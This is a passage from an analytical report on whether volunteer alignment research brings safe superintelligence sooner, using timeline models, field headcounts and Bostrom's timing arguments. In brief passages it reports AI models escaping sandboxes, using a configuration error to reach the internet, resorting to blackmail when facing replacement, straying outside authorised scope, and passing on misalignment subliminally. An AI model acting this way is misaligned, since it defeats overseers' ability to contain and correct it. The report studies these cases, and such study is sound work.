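# Does Volunteer Alignment Research Bring Safe Superintelligence Closer When Its Arrival Date Is Unknown?

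## The claim, the people it concerns and the background

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. AI companies, institutes and universities pay some researchers to do it full time. A looser group of volunteers, students, hobbyists and part-time participants in open programmes also does or supports this research without holding such a post. In this report, "community work" means what this group does.

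One view of volunteer alignment research has two parts. The first is that a certain amount of research must be done before advanced AI is safe to build, and each volunteer contribution leaves less to do. The second is that this brings the benefits of safe advanced AI, such as new medicines, sooner. Someone can accept the first part and reject the second. If companies build their systems on a schedule that doesn't depend on the progress of safety research, finishing that research early may make a good outcome more likely, but it won't change when those systems arrive.

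The opposing view accepts that the contributions are real but holds that they are too small to matter. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, may be only a few years off. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, gives company leaders' own dates for fully automated AI research, which range from mid-2027 to 2035. A student who starts a project this autumn might publish next summer, and someone at a company might read the paper some months after that. By then the systems that mattered may already be running, in which case the student's work would have changed almost nothing, even if it was good.

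### What alignment research tries to solve

"Alignment" concerns only a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains. An aligned system may be too stupid to do what its user wants. A system that runs a huge phishing campaign for a scammer is, in this sense, aligned with the scammer. "AI safety" is a wider term, which Arb Research use for technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It includes alignment and "control", the attempt to get useful work out of a system while assuming that it may be trying to sabotage its overseers.

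Two open problems show what the research is like.

The first is supervision. Companies train chat models partly by having people judge the answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the model writes fifty thousand lines of code, or a proof that nobody on the staff can follow, the judges reward whatever looks right, so the training pushes the model towards answers that look right whether or not they are. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led a team at OpenAI on this problem, wrote in 2023 that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that the alignment techniques of the time would therefore not scale to superintelligence. Their team later disbanded. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Transformer reports that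 he sees models becoming better aligned with every generation but doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people.

The other problem is what research fellows at Anthropic call subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even when the data was rigorously filtered. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model (the underlying network before the further training that gives it its particular character). This matters because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, and filtering out bad text doesn't help when there is nothing bad to find. Nobody yet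 knows what developers should check instead. Volunteers can work on this question because small, freely available models are enough to study a version of it.

Specialists disagree widely about how much of this kind of work remains. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research; he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives two reasons for this sort of optimism. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and seem to pick up a fair understanding of human values from it. AI has also improved in small steps, which lets researchers notice failures and fix them.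 Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist in the field, still fears that there won't be enough time for such fixes.

These are personal judgements, not measurements, but either one makes the case for volunteering harder to make. Volunteers would have little work left to do if Garriga-Alonso is right, and a great deal to do in few years if Yudkowsky is right. They plausibly matter most if the truth is somewhere in between.

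### Dates and differences

A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the date at which some stated level of AI arrives. "Short timelines" means that most of the probability falls within a few years. Someone who gives a 60% chance to superintelligence before 2030 has short timelines, but also thinks it 40% likely that the world will have longer than that. A five-year project that would be useless if superintelligence arrived before 2030 might still be very useful if it didn't.

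The deadline for safety work is when AI becomes powerful enough that misaligned systems could cause irreversible harm. This report calls that moment "arrival", and it may well come before full superintelligence. Every project also has a lag, the time between when it starts and when it first affects how companies build AI. A project with a two-year lag cannot directly help if arrival is eighteen months away, however good the project is.

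A volunteer's marginal contribution is the difference their work makes given all the work that other people do. It can be far from the average contribution. The first person to repeat a surprising experiment tells everyone whether to believe the result, while the tenth tells them very little, even if both spent three weekends on it. Estimating a marginal contribution requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it, including the chance that someone else would have done the same work. If another volunteer would have found the same bug a month later, the first volunteer's contribution is that the bug was found a month earlier.

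### Who does community work, and what it consists of

Pranjal Garg is a fair example of the people involved. He had been applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and had read many project descriptions in the process. So he collected the projects from four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp), labelled each with its research themes, and published the result as *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. It shows which themes the field is backing new researchers to work on.

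Much community work is more technical than that. Replication means running a published experiment again, often on a different model, to see whether the result holds. With subliminal learning, a volunteer might test whether the student model really does fail to pick up the teacher's preference for owls when the two have different base models. Building an evaluation means inventing a situation, deciding in advance what counts as bad behaviour, and running models through it many times. Anthropic's fellows did this with scenarios in which a model faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Those fellows had funding, but somebody with a modest budget can write a similar test.

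A related job is making "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where fruit flies are a common example. The researcher deliberately produces misalignment in a real model, in a toy setting, and then tests remedies whose success or failure can be measured there. According to Transformer, many of the early demonstrations of misalignment came from this approach.

Some volunteers write or maintain open software for other researchers. They can build on tools that companies release, such as Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Arb Research lists among Anthropic's outputs for 2025. Other volunteers do theory, which needs mathematics and patience but hardly any computing. A good part of community work produces no research. People explain papers to newcomers, run reading groups and courses, and keep track of who is working on what. Arb Research's review is an example of this tracking,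 although a grant paid for it. Its compilers, who say they are specialists in almost none of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry and organised some 800 links.

Contributions can also be tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the people employed in the field. When it first appeared, a reader noticed that the spreadsheet listed one organisation, Apart Research, twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. The author agreed to delete the duplicate. This probably took the reader a minute or two, and it made a figure that other people rely on slightly more accurate.

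### Unpaid work and stipended fellowships

Programmes for outsiders range from free online courses to something very like a job. MATS, one of the best-known, is close to a job. For its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among others. OpenAI's own Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring by OpenAI staff. Each fellow has to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, and applicants don't need particular academic credentials.

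That openness is fairly typical. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes that take people from outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and finds that most don't require a doctorate or earlier machine-learning publications. But the programmes run only once or twice a year, and their application windows are short.

A fellow and a volunteer may start with the same background but work under very different conditions. The fellow works full-time, with a mentor who knows which questions are worth asking and a computing budget larger than many people's salaries, while the volunteer may have only one evening a week. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are closer to the volunteer's situation because they are part-time and online. A good record at MATS is therefore weak evidence of what an unpaid hour achieves. Another applicant can also take a place that a fellow turns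 down, but usually nobody makes up the hours that a volunteer decides not to work.

### How large the paid field is

The newest full count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), gives 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one. Three years earlier, the same author had estimated about 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

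These figures are rough estimates. The author checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess". One reader pointed out that his estimates for past years rise whenever he revises them, and suggested that the present number might be 50–100% too low, which would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200 people. The author partly explained the increases by noting that his new model assumes every organisation has had its present size since its founding, which raises the figures for earlier years. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards.

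The same assumption affects the growth rate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth in technical staff at 21% a year, but because it holds every organisation at one size, that figure reflects only new organisations and misses hiring by existing ones. The true rate is probably higher. Transformer estimates that there were about 100 full-time researchers in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times as many by 2025. That is growth of about 29% a year, though the later figure may well come from the same count, in which case it isn't independent support.

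The definition of safety work makes an even bigger difference. The 2025 count has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. For her March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search public profiles and company pages. Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for a bounty, but Anthropic still objected that 119 was far too low. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on a single activity, the everyday adjustment of models' behaviour during and after training.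 Counting that activity as alignment research gives a field of well over a thousand people, while excluding it may give a total nearer 600.

The evidence for 2026 is only suggestive. Another year of 21% growth would raise the headcount from 604 to about 730. LinkedIn reported that demand for AI safety hires rose 91% in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 article in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. But that figure measures demand rather than the number of people employed, and LinkedIn's category ranges from technical research to policy and product work.

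These counts leave out nearly all volunteers, so they can't show how large the community is, but they help show how much time one volunteer adds. A volunteer who puts in five hours a week works an eighth of full-time hours, which adds about one part in 5,000 to the hours of a technical field of 604. If the field is twice that size, the volunteer adds about one part in 10,000. Hours don't measure results, because the value of an idea doesn't depend on how long it took.

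### What the answer depends on

Whether one part in 5,000 is worth anything depends partly on what safety work does. It might raise the chance that superintelligence turns out well, bring forward the date of a safe system, or both, but the volunteer's full claim holds only if it brings the date forward. The value also depends on how much a particular contribution adds given everyone else's work, which could be much more than its share of the hours, or nothing. Finally, it depends on whether the contribution reaches AI developers before superintelligence arrives, which nobody can know while the arrival date is uncertain.

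The last uncertainty is how much of the research AI systems will do themselves. OpenAI's former team under Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and Leike still regards that as a much easier goal than aligning superintelligence directly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has described the fear at AI companies that people will otherwise get "left in the dust". If machines take over most of the research, a volunteer's work today might leave them less to do, help people check their output, or make little difference because the machines could quickly redo it.

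## Two ways safety work can help: a better chance of safety, or an earlier safe system

Volunteers may be able to bring the benefits of superintelligence closer, or they may only be able to make a good outcome more likely. Which is true depends on what AI developers do if they can build superintelligence before anyone knows how to build it safely. Let C be the date when someone can build superintelligence, and S the date when researchers know enough to build it safely.

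If developers wait for safety, superintelligence arrives on the later of the two dates, max(C, S). If C is 2030 and S is 2033, people get it in 2033, and research that moves S to 2032 gives them the benefits a year sooner. If S is instead 2028, moving it to 2027 doesn't bring the arrival date forward, because nobody can build the system before 2030.

If they don't wait, superintelligence arrives at C. Unless the safety work itself makes C earlier, making S earlier can only raise the chance that S comes first.

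Neither date is this sharp. Researchers will probably have methods that work fairly well before they have ones they trust, and "enough" depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept. The two dates still help show what a contribution could do.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the gap S − C follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. Safety research then finishes two years late on average, with about a two-thirds chance of finishing between three years early and seven years late. It has a 65.5% chance of finishing late.

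If developers wait for safety research, making S one day earlier brings the arrival date forward by one day when that research is late, and has no effect when it is early. The average gain is 0.65 days, or nearly 16 hours.

If developers don't wait, the extra day matters only when safety research would otherwise have finished within a day after C. The bell curve's height at zero is 0.074 per year, so the chance that the gap falls within that day is 0.074/365, or about 2 in 10,000.

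For someone more pessimistic about safety research, who assumes a mean gap of ten years, making S one day earlier brings the safe system's arrival forward by 0.98 days if developers wait, but raises the chance of safety by only 0.3 in 10,000 if they don't. A day is a lot for one person to take off S, and how much a volunteer can take off is a separate question.

### Waiting with a limit

Nobody knows whether developers will wait as long as it takes, so each result has to be weighted by its probability. If w is the probability that they will wait, shortening S by one day brings arrival forward by 0.65w days on average and raises the chance of safety by 2(1 − w) in 10,000. If w is a quarter, those gains are about four hours and 1.5 in 10,000.

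A more realistic assumption is that developers will wait for a limited time. A company might hold back a finished system for some months, then launch it anyway because a rival is catching up. The table uses the same bell curve and assumes that developers wait up to a limit and launch once they reach it.

| Longest wait | Chance that safety research is ready at launch | Earlier arrival from one day off S | Added chance of safety from one day off S |
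|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | none | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Six weeks | 35.3% | 12 minutes | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Six months | 38.2% | 54 minutes | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Two years | 50.0% | 3.7 hours | 2.2 in 10,000 |
| Five years | 72.6% | 9.1 hours | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| No limit | 100% | 15.7 hours | none |

For a volunteer, a six-month limit on how long developers would wait is almost the same as no waiting. Earlier arrival is a sizeable benefit only if developers would hold back for years.

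How long a developer can wait depends mostly on what it loses by waiting. A "safety tax" or "alignment tax" is the time, money or capability a developer gives up to build a system safely. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's staff add three experimental alignment datasets to a model's training. Each one reduces the model's capabilities by 1%, and the staff still can't tell whether the model is safe. By then the company's lead has shrunk to a month and the staff badly want to release something.

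Research that lowers the tax can therefore help even if it doesn't change S. If a volunteer finds a way to run a month-long safety check in a day, the check is no better than before, but a company in a hurry is much more likely to run it.

### What the companies did in 2026

Nobody can build superintelligence yet, so no company has faced this choice in full. But in 2026 the leading companies had to decide several times how much speed to give up for safety.

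In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This leaves room for waiting mainly when the company would lose little by it.

OpenAI then paused training twice. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times'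 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

So OpenAI did wait, but for repairs that took days. The work that determines S includes open research problems, such as supervising systems smarter than people, and nobody can predict how long those will take to solve.

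The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant because it concerned the model's alignment. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that the company dropped the plan after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A bad result on an alignment test can evidently stop a product. But Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. A company gives up fairly little by withholding one model when another is two months away, and would give up far more by withholding the first superintelligence.

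Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data.) He said no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if security work wasn't far enough along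 by January. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety-related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow, which might do more for S than the six-week delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical that the delay was real. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. New Claude models still came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But the article also gives a reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about it in October, in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk, and had listed safety measures among the things that could slow its progress relative to competitors.

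Delaying a training run differs from holding back a finished system because it can move C. In the worked example, moving C six weeks later adds 0.85 percentage points to the chance of safety, the same as moving S six weeks earlier. But C is the first date at which *anyone* can build superintelligence, so one company's delay moves C by the full six weeks only if that company would have been first and still is after the delay.

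This also explains why no company is likely to wait for years on its own. A company with a lead of a few months can wait only that long before a rival catches up. Longer waits would require rivals to stop too. In September the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for common rules. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. OpenAI wants industry standards that keep a company from being put at a disadvantage if it takes longer over safety. At the start of December these were only proposals, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still described Anthropic as racing to superintelligence.

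The record fits a limit of weeks to months, which is the second or third row of the table. A company might wait much longer if it faced an obvious danger of extinction rather than a security flaw. But a volunteer who counts on bringing the date forward is relying on developers to wait longer than they have so far.

### Sixteen hours against two in 10,000

The two benefits are measured in different units, so comparing them requires a view about what is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written a paper on each of two such views.

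Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with what looks like an argument for haste. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains something like 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each of them, then every second of delay in settling it loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. (That loss from delay is the "waste" of the title, though later writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction.)

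However, galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could plausibly change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because 10 million years is 1% of a billion. By the same reasoning, cutting the risk by 2 in 10,000 is worth a delay of 200,000 years, so the volunteer who gained 16 hours instead has gained almost nothing by comparison.

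The figure rests on some large assumptions, including that humanity can settle other stars, which may be impossible. But even if humanity had only another thousand years to lose, 2 in 10,000 would still be worth about 74 days, far more than 16 hours. A better objection is that surviving AI doesn't guarantee a long future, since another catastrophe might follow soon after.

Delay also has dangers. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), people who wait for safer AI remain exposed to other existential threats. They should stop waiting once safety research reduces the AI risk, proportionally, no faster than those threats add up. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If, for illustration, the other threats amount to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end them, its arrival 16 hours earlier adds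 about 0.02 in 10,000 to the chance of survival. This is far more than the 16 hours alone are worth on Bostrom's reckoning, but only about a hundredth of what the volunteer achieves if developers don't wait.

The deepest disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom's figure includes people who will exist only if humanity survives, but many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person harms anyone. On a "person-affecting" view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count, so extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

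### If only people now alive count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates that balance. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now alive have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose the choice is between launching now, with a probability x of killing everyone, and never launching. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 33%.

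With these lifespans, both benefits can be measured in days of life. Each day a safe launch is delayed shortens the average person's expected life by about 34 days, because some people die that day who would otherwise have lived for centuries. Taking a day off S therefore adds roughly 22 days of life per person through earlier arrival if developers wait without limit, and roughly 103 days through a better chance of safety if they don't wait at all. The second benefit is nearly five times as large even when people would live for centuries, so earlier arrival matters more only if the probability of unlimited waiting is above about 80%. With the 60-year lifespan, the figures are 0.3 and 4.4 days.

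So far, developers have either ignored safety or insisted on it. Bostrom's paper also covers someone who picks the launch date that gives the longest life expectancy. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if they launch today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

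or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Take a starting risk of 50%. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once and accept the 50%, since waiting achieves so little. At 10% a year it pays to wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to 19%. At 50% a year, 3.9 years is enough to bring it down to 3%.

Faster safety research therefore delays the launch at first, because waiting has become worthwhile, and then brings it forward, because a shorter wait is enough. The risk at launch falls throughout. Here the volunteer does get the hoped-for superintelligence that is both safer and earlier, but only if safety research is already moving fairly quickly and whoever controls the launch is willing to wait for years.

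Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study that system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a six-month wait could achieve more than the table above shows, because it would produce much more than six months of ordinary progress. He also makes the launch date depend on test results, moving it earlier if the system passes and later if it fails. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a small example of this. Bostrom points out that tests help little if the people in charge won't change their plans in response to the results.

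In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other readers objected to the paper's moral premise. People alive today want their children to have children, and would think it a disaster if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily to the end. A calculation that counts only years of life leaves this out, and including it would make extinction worse and a long wait more acceptable. Bostrom says in a note at the head of the online version that judging the best date all things considered would mean weighing other important factors.

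The results are also sensitive to Bostrom's assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and research that cuts it by 1% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Progress in ordinary medicine could matter even more. Bostrom calculates that if doctors could slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, the world could spend 50 more years on AI safety, and fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at today's rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for hurrying depends heavily on that likelihood.

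## How much one contribution reduces the remaining work

S is the date when researchers know enough to build superintelligence safely. If developers don't wait for that date, moving S one day earlier adds about 2 in 10,000 to the chance of safety. Hardly any volunteers can move S by a whole day. On the simplest assumptions, a volunteer who works evenings for a year moves it about 15 minutes earlier.

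### Fourteen minutes

The simplest assumption is that the remaining research takes a fixed number of hours, which people can divide freely among themselves. A volunteer who works 200 hours over a year and is 0.3 times as productive as the average researcher would then remove 60 hours of an average researcher's work. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) assumes this level of productivity for a graduate's first two years in the field.

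*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 people in technical and non-technical work. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the field does 2.2 million hours of work a year, or 60 hours about every 14 minutes. A 60-hour contribution therefore lets the field finish the remaining work about 14 minutes sooner, or about 26 minutes sooner if only the roughly 600 technical people are counted.

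This calculation uses today's rate of work, but it should use the rate when the problem is solved. The volunteer's 60 hours reduce the remaining work without making anyone else faster, so they affect the date only at the end, when the people still working have 60 fewer hours of work to do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expressed this as a formula. If researchers solve a problem in year n, one extra unit of work brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years, where R(n) is the amount of work the field does in that year.

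If the field is working ten times as fast as it is now when it finishes, the volunteer's contribution brings the finish only 1.4 minutes closer. At 21% growth a year, the field would take 12 years to reach that speed, though AI systems that do research could bring the same increase much sooner.

In the example where developers don't wait, taking 14 minutes off S adds about 2 in a million to the chance of safety, and taking off 1.4 minutes adds about 0.2 in a million. But research usually doesn't advance in equal steps, as stuffing envelopes does, so a contribution can add far more than this, or nothing.

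### Replacement and duplication

The usual reason to discount a contribution is that someone else would have made it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and performed most of them, the first surgeon has saved far fewer than 100 lives.

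80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, used to emphasize this argument but came to put less weight on it, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when a candidate turns it down. Even when somebody else takes the job, that person may leave another job unfilled. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes how accepting a job frees the other applicants, one of whom may then fill a job that would have stayed empty.

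The effect of one more person seeking paid work therefore depends on how many extra jobs exist as a result, which is how 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) frames the question. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the number is between zero and one, because an extra worker lowers the wage a little, so employers hire more people and some other workers leave.

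A volunteer doesn't take a job that someone else would have filled, so nearly all of the volunteer's hours add to the field's total. Someone else might still have done the same work, but if the total amount of work is fixed, this reduces the volunteer's contribution less than one might expect. If another researcher would have written the same software tool next year, that researcher can now do a different task, and the field still finishes 14 minutes earlier.

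The hours are wasted if the other researcher writes the tool anyway, perhaps because neither knew about the other. If the chance of this is 40%, the average gain falls from 14 minutes to about nine.

Replaceability matters more for people who compete for a limited number of places. Hazem assumes that 30% of a new researcher's work would not have been done without them, and calls this a judgement call. His evidence against complete replaceability is that applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people who end up doing research grows only 1.25-fold. This might mean that good researchers are scarce, but it might equally mean that places are scarce. In that case, more people compete for each place every year, and whoever gets it is easier to replace.

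### Steps that must follow one another

Some research doesn't go faster when more people work on it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question on LessWrong, takes two examples from the alignment researcher Nate Soares: Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Both seem to have required one person to think for several years in a row. If part of alignment is like this, S is the later of the date when the pile is empty and the date when the serial steps are complete.

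Working on the pile does not bring S forward while the chain is unfinished. A volunteer who shortens the chain does far more than the 14-minute example suggests. If a theorist's next step needs a proof that would take 60 hours, a volunteer who supplies it saves 3% of a working year. Because the chain moves at one person's pace, this brings S forward by 11 days. If developers don't wait, that adds about 22 in 10,000 to the chance of safety.

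This is 1,100 times the gain from sharing out the pile, because 1,100 people were working on the pile and only one on the chain. So if the chain finishes last, a volunteer with a 1 in 1,100 chance of supplying such a step does as much good on average as the volunteer in the 14-minute example. That chance may be hard to reach, because much of the difficulty of serial work is in identifying the next step. A theorist who can describe the missing proof well enough to hand it over has often done most of the thinking.

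How much of alignment is serial depends on whether its hardest parts are theoretical. The LessWrong question assumes they are. Judging by the field's hiring, most organisations either disagree or don't know how to act on that assumption. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the active organisations labelled as theory or "agent foundations" (mathematical work on what goals and agents are) have 12 full-time equivalents between them, out of about 600 in the technical field. Most of the other organisations experiment on existing models. A theorist who volunteers five hours a week adds about 1% to the hours worked in that group, and about 0.02% to the hours worked in the whole technical field.

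When people share work, someone has to divide it and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the tools and organisation for doing this as an input to research, separate from research effort. Progress depends on whichever of the two is scarcer. If organisation is scarcer, another 200 hours of experiments may only add results that nobody has time to read, while a shared test or a well-kept list of open problems could make everyone else's hours more useful.

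### Easy problems first

Researchers tend to solve easier problems first, so the number of problems someone solves is a poor guide to how much work they have saved.

Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a field with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If the easiest takes one unit of work, the hardest takes 125, and the first 50 take only about 8% of the total work. A volunteer who solves the easiest problem has solved 1% of the problems but done only about 0.04% of the work, and the remaining problems are harder on average.

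Solving the easy problem still helps, because someone else would have had to solve it and now has one more unit of time for the hard ones. The contribution is worth whatever that person can do with the time. If a volunteer spends 30 hours on a problem that an expert would have solved in two, the field saves two hours of an expert's time.

Cotton-Barratt also uses this kind of field to show why returns diminish. If difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each doubling of total effort produces about the same benefit. This result doesn't depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. When he assumed they knew nothing and worked on all 100 problems at once, an extra unit of work was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200. Equal benefits per doubling would imply a fifth. The pattern was weaker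 near the end, when few problems were left.

### When nobody knows how much work is left

So far we have treated the total amount of work as fixed but unknown. Perhaps nobody knows even roughly how much work alignment will take. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests that a problem is this uncertain if there is no amount X for which you'd give more than a 30% chance that its difficulty lies between X and 10X.

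Someone this ignorant has no particular reason to expect the solution between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years rather than between 20,000 and 40,000. If they give equal chances to equal multiples, each doubling of effort adds the same probability of success. Let z be the work that the field has done so far, y some much larger amount, and p the probability that y is enough. Then the chance of having solved the problem after a total of x is

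p × ln(x/z) / ln(y/z)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of work at x adds

p / (x × ln(y/z))

to that chance. As x grows this falls in proportion to 1/x, so doubling the total effort halves the value of one more hour.

Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem that researchers have at least an even chance of solving by the time they have done a thousand times as much work as they have today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling adds five percentage points to the chance of a solution. If the field will have done 15,000 researcher-years of work by the time anyone needs the answer, one more researcher-year adds 4.8 in a million to that chance. The volunteer's 60 hours are 0.03 of a researcher-year and add about 0.14 in a million, a fourteenth of the figure in the 14-minute example.

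In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt defines the x in this formula as all the work that people will do on the problem before they need a solution, including work done after the volunteer has stopped. If the field grows so much that the total reaches 150,000, an hour given today is worth a tenth as much.

The next researcher therefore also adds less than the average one. Doubling a field from 500 people to 1,000 doesn't double its chance of success, so dividing the whole field's effect equally overstates what each additional person contributes. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* does this in its middle estimate. It gives the field a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 5%, treats that as a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, and divides by 2,500 researchers. By this estimate, each researcher reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000 over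 five years, or saves one life for every five minutes of work. If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher's share is smaller, but the guess about the whole field's effect matters far more. The same post's low estimate per researcher is a thousand times smaller.

### Where the logarithm fails

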